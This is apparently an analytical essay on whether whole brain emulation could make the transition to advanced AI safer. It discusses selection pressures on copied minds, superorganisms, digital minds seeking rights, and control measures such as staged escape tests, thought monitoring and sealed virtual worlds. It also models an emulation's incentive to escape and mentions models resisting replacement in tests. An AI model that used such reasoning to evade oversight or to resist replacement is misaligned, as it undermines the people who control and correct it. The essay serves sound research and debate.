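Bostrom, as Eth reads him, leaned towards building AI from scratch first. The brain's design limits what an emulation can become, so someone would eventually build a more powerful AI anyway, and humanity would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replies that emulations could make the second transition safer. Let *d* be the chance of catastrophe if people build AI from scratch without help, *e* the chance that emulations cause one, and *d′* the chance of catastrophe from AI built later with their help. Emulation first is better if

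(1 − *e*)(1 − *d′*) > 1 − *d*

If *d* is 20% and *e* is 5%, the emulations need to bring *d′* below about 16%. A good team might well manage that. But the formula leaves out the chance that work on emulation produces neuromorphic AI first, and Eth supports speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't raise that chance.

### Human faults are familiar

Sandberg's post was a reply to Richard Loosemore, who thought that engineers might be able to control an AI's motivation but could not control an uploaded human's at all. Sandberg granted that human motivation is "messy and unreliable" but called it "a fairly known factor". People have long experience of building working societies out of unreliable individuals, using means such as police and markets, and emulations would respond to many of the same pressures.

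Psychologists already know a good deal about people, so, as Salamon's abstract points out, a project could choose candidates and design institutions that reward honesty before the first emulation existed. It is much harder to prepare like this for an AI whose design nobody has yet thought of. A familiar kind of mind can still be dangerous, however. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon told the audience that emulations would share our values, but acknowledged the downside with a slide showing marching soldiers.

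*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion between Sandberg, davidad and others, distinguishes "human-like" minds from "humanish" ones, which look and behave like people but work differently. Knowledge of human psychology is a good guide only to the first kind. One participant expected experiments to show which kind an emulation was by checking whether its responses had the same causes as those in a living brain.

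The memo's main reply is that researchers may understand language models better than they understand people. They can look inside a model, and by the time emulations exist, developers will have spent far more effort designing, aligning and testing models than anyone has spent on a person. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy human might not stay trustworthy in the strange circumstances of an emulation.

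This is a strong reply, but it slightly understates how well emulations could be studied, since they are software too. Engineers could record every simulated neuron, pause Ruth in the middle of a decision and replay it with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a living person. But they wouldn't understand the activity well, and they could afford far fewer tests than with a language model. At the memo's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, a thousand ten-minute tests at normal speed would cost nearly $7 million. A language model could write a thousand 2,000-word replies for under $100.

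Some useful tests would be cruel. To learn how Ruth behaves under pressure, testers might have to convince her that her son was in danger. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. With an emulation, those two aims would often conflict.

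### Choosing whom to copy

Whoever runs the first scanner can decide whom to scan. Eth expects the early choices to be fairly good, because more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, and because the public would probably debate each candidate. The people chosen could then work on alignment. The organiser of the davidad discussion says the appeal is running alignment researchers faster, rather than finding ways to make each one more productive. OpenAI had proposed automating the same research with AI, but a copied human might offer a better guarantee of good motives than a language model.

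Salamon's talk describes further advantages of running a mind as software. Operators could save a copy of a researcher at her most productive and return to it whenever her concentration or mood declined. They could also expose that copy to the same temptation repeatedly, with small variations, and she would never remember the earlier attempts. Salamon compared this to the panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, and accepted that moral objections might prevent it.

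Market forces may override careful selection of which people to copy. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a society of emulations in which, Eth points out, employers copy whoever is most profitable. Hanson expects the typical emulation to be more patient, law-abiding and trustworthy than people today, which would help. But the economy would be much more competitive, and firms might treat safety precautions as optional.

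The pool of candidates would also be small at first, because a destructive scan would attract only people willing to die for the project or convinced that they would survive. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considers it reassuring if the first widely used emulations are stable, loyal and humane, but the title raises the possibility that they won't be.

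Copying also makes the choice of each candidate matter more. Suppose one candidate in a thousand passes the screening while hiding a desire for power. A staff of 1,000 different people would include about one such person, and colleagues might notice. If the project instead made 1,000 copies of a single candidate, there would be a one in a thousand chance that the whole staff secretly shared that desire.

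### Slower change and a longer lead

An AI built from scratch might improve its own design very quickly. Sandberg expected emulations to improve more slowly, because the brain is messy and expensive to run. Their owners could get more thinking done by running more copies or running them faster, but making each one cleverer would take time. Other people and institutions could therefore adapt, and no single agent would be likely to dominate. Eth adds that a bad emulation would be less alarming than a bad AI of another kind, since billions of beings with human-level intelligence already exist and none has taken over the world. (None of them could copy themselves, however.)

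Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, while computers are still slow enough to make its effects gradual. They also think the danger depends heavily on computer security, because emulations are more likely to destabilise international politics if attackers can easily steal computing time.

Salamon and Shulman also hoped that emulations would ease an arms race. America was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, those researchers would have 4,000 years of working time to make their AI safe. Faster computers would speed up the emulations as well as the AI programs they were studying, so the programs would not outpace them. Emulations might also take a longer view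 than living people, since they could expect to live indefinitely and would already have seen one technology transform the world.

These two arguments conflict, because gradual change requires slow or scarce emulations, while the longer lead requires fast ones. Current estimates suggest that slow emulations are more likely. At the memo's top speed of about five times human pace, a four-year lead would provide 20 years of working time and a six-month lead would provide two and a half, which is useful but far less than 4,000 years.

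Gradual change is not assured either. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Hanson agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the usefulness of an emulation has a sharp threshold. A model that is nearly good enough may produce only gibberish or seizures until one more improvement makes it employable. How sudden the change is depends on which technology arrives last. In Sandberg's 2014 model, there was plenty of warning when hardware was the last obstacle, because researchers could emulate small animals while they waited for bigger computers. Neuroscience, where a breakthrough could be sudden, came last in 35% of scenarios.

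If the breakthrough in emulation came today, the shortage of chips would limit its effects. By the memo's estimate, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. A breakthrough in the 2060s, after decades of cheaper computing, might face no such limit. This supports Eckersley and Sandberg's view that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, though nobody knows how to make that happen.

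### What people would want on reflection

People often want things they would reject if they thought for longer. Yudkowsky once proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Emulations might help work out what this volition is. Eth suggests that a well-coordinated group of emulations from different cultures, improving themselves carefully, would begin to embody it.

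Engineers could also use an emulation as a reference for checking other AI. Suppose they have emulated a woman named Ruth and want to know whether, on reflection, she would give up some of her son's inheritance to help strangers. They could start ten copies from the same saved state, let each spend a year reading and arguing, and present the arguments to each in a different order. If all ten reached the same view, it would probably reflect something stable in Ruth. If they reached different views, her considered view might depend on which arguments she heard first. Experimenters can't run this test on a living person, who can hear an argument for the first time only once.

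Eth also thinks emulations could help train AI. Some methods teach an AI human values by having people rate its behaviour, and fast emulations could provide far more ratings. Engineers could also connect an AI directly to an emulated brain so that it served that person's wishes, which should be easier than connecting it to a living brain. This is a version of Musk's idea of merging with AI that requires no surgery. But Eth relied on Hanson's guess that emulations might think 1,000 times faster than people. At five times human speed, they would have only a small advantage over living raters.

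The memo questions whether engineers would need an emulation as a reference. Language models already contain detailed information about human values, and researchers can interview and experiment on living people without killing them. Emulation research would yield any useful discoveries about how the brain forms values long before it produced a finished emulation. One person might also be a poor guide to humanity, so researchers might need to scan many.

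The first of these points is weaker than it looks, since digital clones predict what people say much better than what they do when a choice costs them money. The point about living people is stronger, because they can make choices that cost them money in a laboratory today. An emulation would add the ability to rerun a long period of reflection, but according to the memo, reflection is the hardest thing to emulate, speed up and check. Over a year, a slight error in the learning rules could distort Ruth's conclusions, and nobody would know what the real Ruth would have concluded. Running the ten copies at normal speed would also cost about $3.5 billion.

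### Late, expensive and outclassed

The memo's broadest objection is that emulations will arrive too late. Its author, a LessWrong user named as djbinder in PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*, expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Even with that AI's help, emulation would take about another year: 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons behave and change, 2 to 4 to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 to scan and reconstruct a human brain. AI built from scratch would keep improving during that time.

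Emulations would also be a very expensive way to get work done. At one to five times human speed, each hour's worth of human thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model, though future models may need more chips each.

The price of running an emulation could fall. One well-known estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's useful work is about a thousandth of what the memo allows for a detailed emulation. If engineers could achieve that whole saving, an emulation would cost $40 an hour, less than many professionals charge. They might try distillation, which means training a smaller network to reproduce what the emulation does. The smaller network might match Ruth for a few seconds at fairly low cost, but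 to learn how her beliefs and attachments change over years, it would need examples from years of running the full emulation. Until it had them, it would be a digital clone trained on unusually good data, with many of the same uncertainties about its motives as other clones.

Even a cheap emulation would probably do worse than purpose-built AI at most tasks. Evolution had to build the brain from living cells, and much of what the brain does has nothing to do with abstract thought. The reason to use an emulation would therefore have to be something that requires a particular human being, such as that person's values or judgement. According to the memo, this is possible, but living people with good AI tools could usually provide the same thing.

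The economic argument against emulations is convincing for a large workforce but weaker for a small group in positions where trust matters more than output. Running twenty emulations all year would cost about $7 billion, a few per cent of what the memo says the world spends on AI research. But the same money would pay for around 17,500 living experts, so the emulations would have to do something those people couldn't.

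### If governments halted further AI development

The memo treats an international halt to AI development as the scenario most favourable to emulation. It puts the chance that emulations would be useful in principle at 10%, and the chance that politics would then allow a halt also at 10%, so the chance of both is 1%. These figures are guesses, and they don't show how valuable emulations would be if a halt happened.

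Suppose a halt has the same chance of collapsing each month, as the memo assumes, and lasts *L* years on average. If emulation takes *T* years to develop, the chance that it arrives before the halt collapses is

P = e^(−T/L)

The memo uses one year for *T*, assuming that human-level AI does most of the scientific work. If governments stopped AI at about its present level, scientists wouldn't have that help, and 20 years would be closer to Schons's estimate for a generic human brain.

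| Average length of halt | Emulation takes 1 year | Emulation takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 10 years | 90% | 14% |
| 30 years | 97% | 51% |

The objection about timing holds unless the halt is very long or comes late enough for AI to be excellent at neuroscience. But if the halt comes that late, the AI that could build emulations within a year would already be close to the kind people were afraid of.

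According to the memo, spending $100 million on early research before human-level AI arrives might bring emulation forward by 0.3 months. Even with the most favourable rate of collapse, this would raise the chance of finishing in time by less than one percentage point. That is a good argument against spending the money now, but it doesn't show that emulations would be useless once they existed.

A halt would also mean that emulations no longer had to compete with ever-better AI, and governments that distrusted machines might pay a high price for human judgement. But there would be less need for speed, so living researchers could spend 30 years on alignment for far less money, and nobody would have to trust a new kind of mind. The halt would have to cover emulations too, since emulated researchers could design new AI just as living ones can.

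The halt therefore answers the objection that emulation would come too late and be outclassed, but it also makes ordinary emulated researchers less necessary. They would matter most if living people could not solve alignment however long they worked, and in that case merely copying human researchers might not be enough either.

### Enhancing an emulation

A more ambitious plan is to make the emulation itself superintelligent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true emulation could be very helpful, because it might make itself more intelligent and then somehow stop other AI from killing everyone. If it kept its original motives, the world would have a superintelligence that cared about people.

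Running Ruth faster, or running more copies of her, would not change her brain's design. Enhancing her further would mean changing that design, perhaps by adding neurons to her cortex or altering how her synapses learn. Salamon noted that evolution improved brains by trying variations and that engineers could do the same, keeping whatever worked and copying it immediately. But she warned that edited brains could "become inhuman fast".

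The case for trusting an emulation rests on its being a close copy, and every edit makes it less close. The edits would move Ruth back along Eth's curve, from the safe end towards neuromorphic AI. According to the memo, making someone much smarter is a far larger change than the chemical changes that already alter personality. Its effects might be harder to interpret than those of changing an artificial system whose design the engineers controlled.

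Small risks would also add up. Suppose that each edit has a 1% chance of damaging Ruth's motives. The chance that 100 edits would all be harmless is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If tests caught nine out of ten harmful edits and engineers reversed them, the chance of avoiding lasting damage would rise to about 90%. But some damage takes a year to appear. Testing 100 edits one after another, for a subjective year each, would cost around $7 billion and take 20 years even at five times human speed, which would be feasible only during a long halt.

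Emulations would have some protection that other enhanced minds lack. Eth expects them to avoid changes that would turn them into people they didn't want to be, for the same reason that Ruth would refuse a drug that made her indifferent to her son. Engineers could also save an unedited copy of Ruth and run it after each edit to question the edited version, because the copy would know better than any psychologist what Ruth cared about before the changes.

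She would still find it hard to judge what she heard. People's values change when they learn more, and many are glad of it. If the enhanced Ruth said she now cared about strangers' children as much as her own son, the original might think her wiser, or might think the edits had destroyed the love she most wanted to keep. The original could refuse further changes, but a much cleverer successor might persuade her to allow them.

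## What could make human motives dangerous at machine speed and scale?

A faithful copy of a person keeps the bad motives along with the good ones. Ordinary people want status and revenge, favour their own group and fear death. Most of them do little harm, partly because they are weak, busy and mortal, and live among people who can stop them. Suppose Ruth hates a colleague who took the credit for her work, and sometimes imagines ruining him. She would have only her evenings to do it, his friends would defend him, and in ten years she will probably have forgotten him.

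An emulation of Ruth would have fewer of these limits. It could copy itself, so that one copy did her job while ten others pursued the grudge. At five times human speed, each copy would have five weeks to plot for every week that passed for him. Backups would let it outlive him, so a plan that took decades would be worth starting. It might edit out the guilt that had held her back. It could also get away from the people whose good opinion kept her decent, since a copy on a rented server would have no neighbours and no recognisable face. A living Ruth with a brain implant would gain much less, because she still couldn't copy herself.

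Engineers can also copy, save, speed up and edit AI built from scratch, usually at far lower cost. But such an AI would use these advantages differently from the emulation. The coffee robot, for example, would never hold a grudge, so it would not use them to take revenge.

### Does power make people worse?

If power corrupts, even a kind person's emulation might become dangerous. In a typical experiment, psychologists make some volunteers feel powerful, for instance by asking them to write about a time they controlled someone else, and then give everyone a chance to help, share or cheat. Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*. On average, a temporary sense of power had no significant effect on how helpful or generous people were, though the effect varied with how visible their behaviour was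 to others.

*When those who know do share* reports an effect of power on information sharing that shrank over three experiments. The researchers gave people high or low power and counted how many important facts they shared that only they had known. In the first experiment (127 participants), among people told to concentrate on the task, those with high power shared an average of 0.80 facts and those with low power shared 1.71. That gap of 0.91 fell to 0.47 in the second experiment and 0.34 in the third. In all three, powerful people shared most when the researchers had given them a goal for the group.

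Related research has a poor replication record. Independent teams have made at least 52 attempts to repeat social priming experiments, in which a small cue is supposed to change behaviour, and none produced a significant effect in the original direction. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* tested a related claim, that people of higher social class behave less ethically, and found no effect of class in its student sample. It also notes an inconsistency in one of the original results. A coefficient of −0.24 with a standard error of 0.18 gives a test statistic of about −1.3, but the original paper reported −2.34.

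Feeling powerful for ten minutes doesn't have all the same effects as having power. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 245 samples and found that real power makes people feel powerful, which leads them to pursue rewards more and hold back less. But it also directly makes them hold back more, perhaps because they have responsibilities and more to lose.

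*Cheating at the Top* offers another explanation for corrupt leaders. The study measured how forceful and coercive people were and gave them opportunities to cheat for personal gain. A dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. If domineering people are also more likely to seek power, leaders will seem corrupt even if power doesn't change them.

This suggests that whom the first projects copy matters more than how power changes the copies afterwards. That is somewhat reassuring if the people copied are carefully chosen, but not if they pushed to be first. The evidence is of little use for predicting extreme cases, because no laboratory can give someone unaccountable power over thousands of people for a century. It is even less useful for predicting the behavior of AI built from scratch, which may not respond to power as people do.

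### Selection can change a population without changing anyone

Suppose that power leaves every emulation's character alone. The population could still get worse. Imagine a company that employs emulations of two people. Ruth works 50 hours a week and then spends time with her son, while Max works 51. The company makes copies in proportion to output, so Max's copies increase 2% faster each month. If *p* is Max's share of the staff this month, next month it is

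p′ = 1.02p / (1.02p + 1 − p)

Each month therefore multiplies the ratio of Maxes to Ruths by 1.02. If one worker in a hundred is a Max at the start, the staff changes like this:

| Months | Max's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 116 | 9% |
| 232 | 50% |
| 464 | 99% |

If the company makes copies monthly, Max takes over in 39 years, even though no copy of Ruth has changed her mind about anything. With daily copying, it would take 15 months. Among living people, at 25 years to a generation, it would take 11,600 years, which is one reason nobody worries much about this kind of selection today.

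Selection favours whatever leads to more copies, even if Max isn't malicious and an extra hour of work does no harm by itself. This might be diligence, but it might also be lying to customers or flattering the manager who decides whom to copy. An employer who could measure honesty and cared about it could make selection favour honesty, but employers have little reason to pay for Ruth's love of one particular boy.

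In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied this kind of argument to any intelligent software that people can copy cheaply. AI built from scratch is therefore equally subject to the danger, and companies already run more copies of the models that customers prefer. Emulations have more to lose only because they would start with human attachments.

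### Hanson's emulation economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) explores where such selection might lead. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. She agrees if the copy could repay a loan for its hardware and still earn enough to find life worth living. For the same reason, she keeps agreeing to more copies until wages fall to her minimum. A few lawyers like her would be enough to push everyone's pay down to roughly the lowest wage any of them will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of the one who accepts that wage.

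The winners would be capable people who value life even when it is hard or short. They would see the end of a short-lived copy as something like forgetting a party after drinking too much. They would give up pleasures that didn't pay for themselves in the long run. Children would be a poor investment, but Hanson thinks the desire for them might be the hardest value to change. Lenders could speed this up by seeking people with extreme and pliable values. Some might even use the equivalent of drugs or torture, rerunning each attempt from the same starting point. Hanson doesn't advocate this, and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

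In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a whole society of emulated human minds. Most wages go to copies of about 1,000 people. Copies that last no longer than a day do most of the work, and emulations work perhaps 12 hours a day for little more than the cost of running them. In a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he says they typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Biological humans retire and, as a group, grow rich from their investments. Hanson doesn't think this would be a bad world for emulations, and he expects most of them to be glad to exist.

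The economist Bryan Caplan objects on Econlib (2016) that employers would choose to emulate the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and that these emulations would pose no serious threat. A second Econlib post adds that they would differ only modestly from other AI. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander is more pessimistic in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He writes that an employer who controlled an emulation's attention and reward centres could produce workers who wanted to think only about the task in front of them, and that if 99% of people found this horrifying, employers could copy the other 1%.

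If Caplan and Alexander are right, human motives might not survive long enough to be dangerous. Alexander also doubted that emulations would arrive before AI, whereas Hanson expected them to arrive when AI was less than halfway to human ability. Hanson's forecast looks poor now, because AI has come so far and nobody has emulated even a worm.

Caplan also considers what would happen if emulations remained more like us. Suppose that each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. The chance that it has happened after *n* generations is

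1 − 0.995ⁿ

After 100 generations this is about 40%, and Caplan, following Hanson's assumptions about speed, thinks about that many would pass in one human year. The result depends almost entirely on speed. At five times human speed, a 25-year generation takes five human years, and the risk is about 0.1% a year. The formula assumes that the risk never changes, although each peaceful generation might make the next more peaceful. The same arithmetic applies to any fast AI that keeps getting new chances to rebel.

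### Copies that act as one organisation

A docile workforce is only as safe as whoever directs it. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members will die for their shared aims. Managers would save one copy of a person, test its loyalties exhaustively, and make as many copies of it as they needed. Each would work briefly, consent to deletion before experience could change its values, and be replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state.

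Some people might already accept being deleted if other copies of them continued. Those who agree with Derek Parfit about identity may not mind which copy continues. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death. Shulman suggests that someone who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects.

These groups, which Shulman calls superorganisms, would have large economic advantages. They could always use a worker at her freshest. They could try a new kind of training on thousands of copies, keep the best ones and delete the others. They could agree to limit how many copies they put on the market, without needing a court to enforce the agreement. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them.

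Superorganisms could also be willing to fight wars that would kill most of their members. Suppose that a surprise nuclear attack would destroy the enemy completely, but that retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. An ordinary citizen of the attacking country would be horrified by a 90% chance of death. Members of a superorganism would regard the loss much as they regard everyday deletion. If the survivors could double their hardware every month, their numbers would recover in less than four months, because they would need to grow tenfold and four doublings is a sixteenfold increase.

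Shulman also sees possible benefits. Police who never changed their minds could maintain a permanent tyranny, but they could equally protect a liberal constitution. Two countries that distrusted each other could exchange inspectors, then reset them to a saved state so that they took no secrets home. Superorganisms might even agree to and enforce limits that stop the ruthless competition Hanson describes.

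In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that shared values would spread so far. Loyalty is common in families and firms but much weaker in nations, even though nations would gain enormously from it. A person's values may also be hard to separate from the rest of the mind, so copies that adapt to different jobs will tend to develop different values. Resetting them prevents this but erases what they have learned. Property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. Hanson concludes that copying might make organisations somewhat larger, but not nearly enough for one to rule everybody.

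This reply works well for the economy, where firms that stop learning tend to lose. It is less reassuring about armies and secret police, whose commanders may care more about loyalty than new ideas. The tyranny Shulman describes also requires only one country to adopt the method.

Shulman described groups of copied minds whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. AI built from scratch fits this description better than emulations do. Every copy of a language model starts from the same saved state, and developers don't have to find a person who shares Parfit's view that personal identity isn't what matters in survival. Some models have resisted replacement in tests, but retraining reduced this.

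### Minds that ask to be free

Lucius Caviola, who studies attitudes to digital minds, describes how humans could lose control to minds that share their values. He distinguishes willing servants, which are content to be property, from minds that want to run their own lives, as an accurate emulation of Ruth would.

Buyers might demand minds with human-like motives. A lonely person may find a servant's friendship worthless because the servant could never have refused it. A digital clone of a dead husband wouldn't be much like him if it didn't mind being switched off. People who upload themselves will want to be free afterwards, and people who create digital children may want the same for them. Others might think it wrong to make any mind servile. Researchers who simulate people to predict their behaviour might also need to include the desire for freedom, or the predictions would be wrong.

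If these minds asked for rights, people might agree out of decency, or a court might decide that existing laws already covered them. Caviola and Bradford Saad collected forecasts from experts, who expected about half of citizens to support basic protection from harm for digital minds within ten years of the first ones, and about a third to support wider civil rights. If digital minds could vote, power could shift very quickly. In a country with 50 million human voters, a million digital citizens who doubled their numbers every year would be the majority after six years.

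Digital minds could harm humans without being cruel. If the resources for one comfortable human life could support thousands of happy digital people, a government that valued everyone's happiness might decide to let humanity dwindle. Caviola compares this to how people might treat a group of humans if it cost a trillion dollars to give that group good lives. Digital minds might still keep humans out of affection for their ancestors, respect for property or an interest in preserving old species, especially if humans used only a tiny fraction of the available resources. Caviola also suggests separate territories, with humans governing Earth and digital minds governing elsewhere.

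Cheap copying could leave digital minds too poor to dominate anyone. An emulation who asked for a raise would compete with copies who didn't, and an employer could break a strike by copying a worker who opposed unions. Wages would fall towards the cost of computing and electricity, as they do in the economy Hanson describes. A few emulations might still grow rich from scarce assets, such as chips or legal rights to their own personalities. This is a strong reason to doubt that digital minds would dominate economically, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would dominate politically, because poor emulations could still vote.

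The problem is remote for emulations because today's chips could run so few of them. Language models that asked for freedom could become numerous much sooner because they need far less hardware. But developers would have more control over whether a model asked, and voters would have less reason to believe the request was sincere.

### Restraints that would wrong a person

Developers could keep a human-like mind under strict control until they trusted it. Bradley and Saad use a fictional emulation, Emma, to explain why this might be deeply wrong. A company builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She eventually thinks as well as an adult human and, according to the science of her time, is conscious. The company's safety measures look sensible only if one ignores their effects on her.

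| Safety measure | Danger it reduces | What it does to Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Making her believe she has escaped, and watching what she does | Good behaviour that is only for show | Deceives her |
| Monitoring all her thoughts | Secret plans | Takes away her privacy |
| Altering her brain until unwanted thoughts stop | Harmful goals | Brainwashes her |
| Deleting versions that choose badly | Release of a dangerous copy | Kills those versions |
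| Keeping her in a sealed virtual world | Escape | Imprisons her, though she is innocent |
| Holding back her abilities | Misuse of power | Stunts her |

Bradley and Saad identify four more wrongs. The company creates her for its own purposes, makes her suffer, puts her to work without fair pay, and gives her no political voice.

The company could defend itself in several ways, but each has problems. It could give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh the harm, but doing someone a favour doesn't entitle you to hurt her, and pleasure for a later copy can't compensate an earlier copy that no longer exists. It could ask for Emma's consent, but it starts shaping her opinions before she can have any, and a test that depends on fooling her doesn't work if she is fully informed. It could try to make her love serving people, but engineers can't install that love at the start, so they would have to produce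 it by the same manipulation. It could say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win, but if every company reasoned like this, they would create the race they feared.

Emma might not be conscious, but Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would require the company to justify itself, because it makes so many copies and tests them for so long. They say that nobody has described an ethical method, but they don't claim that one is impossible.

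Emma is worse off than an emulated individual in one respect, because she is a composite and nobody could ask for her consent beforehand. Ruth, by contrast, could agree before her scan to staged tests and constant monitoring. Ruth's consent would carry some weight, as it does when people volunteer for experiments that involve deception, but it would carry less if her emulation later begged for the tests to stop.

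The conflict could also arise with AI built from scratch. Bradley and Saad argue that some successors of today's models will show enough markers of consciousness to merit moral consideration. These restraints are more likely to wrong a system in ways we recognise if it is more human, though a stranger system might suffer in ways that nobody could recognise or imagine. Among other policies, Bradley and Saad suggest a tax that rises with the strength of a system's markers of moral status and the severity of its treatment.

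### Would mistreatment give it a reason to fight back?

Any capable agent may resist confinement because it can't carry out its plans from inside. An emulated human might also hate its captors. Suppose that freedom is worth *G* to Ruth's emulation, that a failed escape would cost her *L*, and that her chance of success is *q*. If she is purely self-interested, she should try when

qG > (1 − q)L

If she also gets satisfaction *R* from hurting the company, whether or not she escapes, she should try when

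qG + R > (1 − q)L

Without resentment, and with *G* at 10 and *L* at 40, she needs better than an 80% chance of success. If *R* is 10, just over 60% is enough. The company can raise *L* by threatening a harsher punishment, but this may also raise *R*. Treating her decently lowers *R*. It also lowers *G*, because freedom adds less to a life that is already good. The numbers are invented, and fear or conscience might stop her anyway.

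Hanson made a similar case for fair treatment in 1994. He argued that short people could kill the tall but don't, because some of their best friends are tall and because another group, such as blond people, might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, and slaves and segregated classes have often rebelled. Hanson therefore advised letting emulations live, work and lend money alongside everyone else, and thought it might be especially unwise to treat them as property. He added in a note that the argument also applies to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

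Owners may have reasons to be cruel to emulations. Hanson doubts that pain would motivate skilled emulations, because employers rarely use it in advanced jobs today. Caplan replies on Econlib that today's workers would quit if employers did. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked hard because they feared execution. An emulation that can't leave its server is more like those scientists than like today's workers.

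A company could erase an emulation's memories of mistreatment, as Emma's company does. But she might later learn what happened from a document or another copy, and would then have a new reason for anger. Treating an emulation decently isn't enough to make it safe either, since plenty of well-treated people still want power.

AI built from scratch needn't have any equivalent of *R*. A language model might have learned from human writing to play a resentful character, but developers can try to train this out without having to overcome an evolved appetite for revenge.

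### A ruler who copies himself

A dictator could have his brain scanned and emulated without an ethics committee's approval. Dictators are limited now because they depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders, and because they die. Much of Stalin's terror ended with his death in 1953. An emulated ruler could keep backups and stay in office indefinitely. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects strong central rule to become easier, because leaders could think faster than other people and put short-lived copies of themselves in positions of trust. Shulman imagines as many police copies as there are other residents, each reset before it could develop doubts.

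However, copies of a vain ruler would be bad subordinates. Like him, each would want to be in charge, and each would know how he thinks. Resetting them every evening would stop them from plotting only if they accepted it, and copies of a man who uploaded himself because he was afraid to die probably wouldn't. He would do better to copy his most loyal bodyguard. Shulman's method would work best for a fanatic who cared about a cause and didn't mind which copy served it. Such a person might seem selfless, and could pass a screening test designed to catch greedy and domineering people.

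The cost would also hold a ruler back at first. The ruler of a rich country could afford an inner circle of 20 emulations at $40,000 an hour each. But an emulated police officer for each of ten million residents would cost about $3.5 quadrillion a year, roughly 30 times the output of the world economy.

He could instead staff the police with AI built from scratch. It would be far cheaper, and if its developers had trained it to obey him, it would never refuse to fire on a crowd. This part of the danger doesn't depend on emulation and could arrive much sooner. The ruler would still die, but his successors could train a digital clone on his speeches and claim to govern on its advice. As with the video of Christopher Pelkey forgiving his killer, nobody could check whether the ruler would have agreed with what his clone said.

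## Does research towards emulation raise the risk before any emulation exists?

Research towards emulation could raise the risk before any emulation exists. To emulate a person, researchers would first have to learn a great deal about how brains learn and plan. An AI company could use that knowledge long before anyone knew enough to copy a person's motives, such as love for a child. The likely result is neuromorphic AI, which might be as able as a person without having a person's motives. How much this raises the risk depends on which parts of the brain researchers work out first, and on whether AI companies still need to learn anything from the brain.

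### Why ability might come out of the brain before motives

Bostrom predicted in The Conversation that work on emulation would lead to neuromorphic AI first. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, explains that this matters because an AI that copied only a few key insights from the brain might be very unlike a human.

Steven Byrnes argues that the brain's layout makes this order likely. The cortex seems to run one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, so someone who works out how a small patch of it learns may know roughly how all of it learns. The steering part has many groups of neurons, each with its own job, and understanding the ones that track loneliness, for example, doesn't explain compassion. Byrnes adds that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning part. They ask how a reward changes what an animal has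 learned, but seldom how the brain calculates the reward.

Suppose a laboratory publishes the cortex's learning rule in 2040. A company could build a large artificial cortex and reward it for making money, or anything else the company could measure. The system might learn as flexibly as Ruth, but nothing in it would make a child's safety matter to it.

Even Anna Salamon, who favoured emulation, was unsure that anyone could make it come first. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. In the talk, Salamon pointed out that these would also speed up brain-like AI, and left open which technology would gain more.

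### Two transitions instead of one

Even if emulation comes first, Bostrom worries about a second dangerous transition, to AI built from scratch. Emulations would probably bring that transition forward, since they could do the research faster than living people. *Superintelligence 27*, another set of notes on the book, lists reasons the second transition might go better than it would without emulations. The new AI would be less of a shock to a world that already contained many fast minds, and its controllers would be closer to it in ability. The group that built the first emulations might also have a long lead over its rivals. Bostrom still could not tell whether two transitions would be safer than one.

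Suppose, for illustration, that emulations have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and that, if they don't, the later AI has a 10% chance of causing one. The combined risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%.

| What arrives first | Chance of catastrophe (invented) |
|---|---|
| Emulation, followed by AI built from scratch | 14.5% |
| AI built from scratch | 20% |
| Neuromorphic AI | 30% |

If a big push on emulation research were certain to produce either emulation or neuromorphic AI first, and *n* is the chance that it produced neuromorphic AI, the total risk would be

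14.5% × (1 − *n*) + 30% × *n*

This is below 20% only if *n* is less than about 35%.

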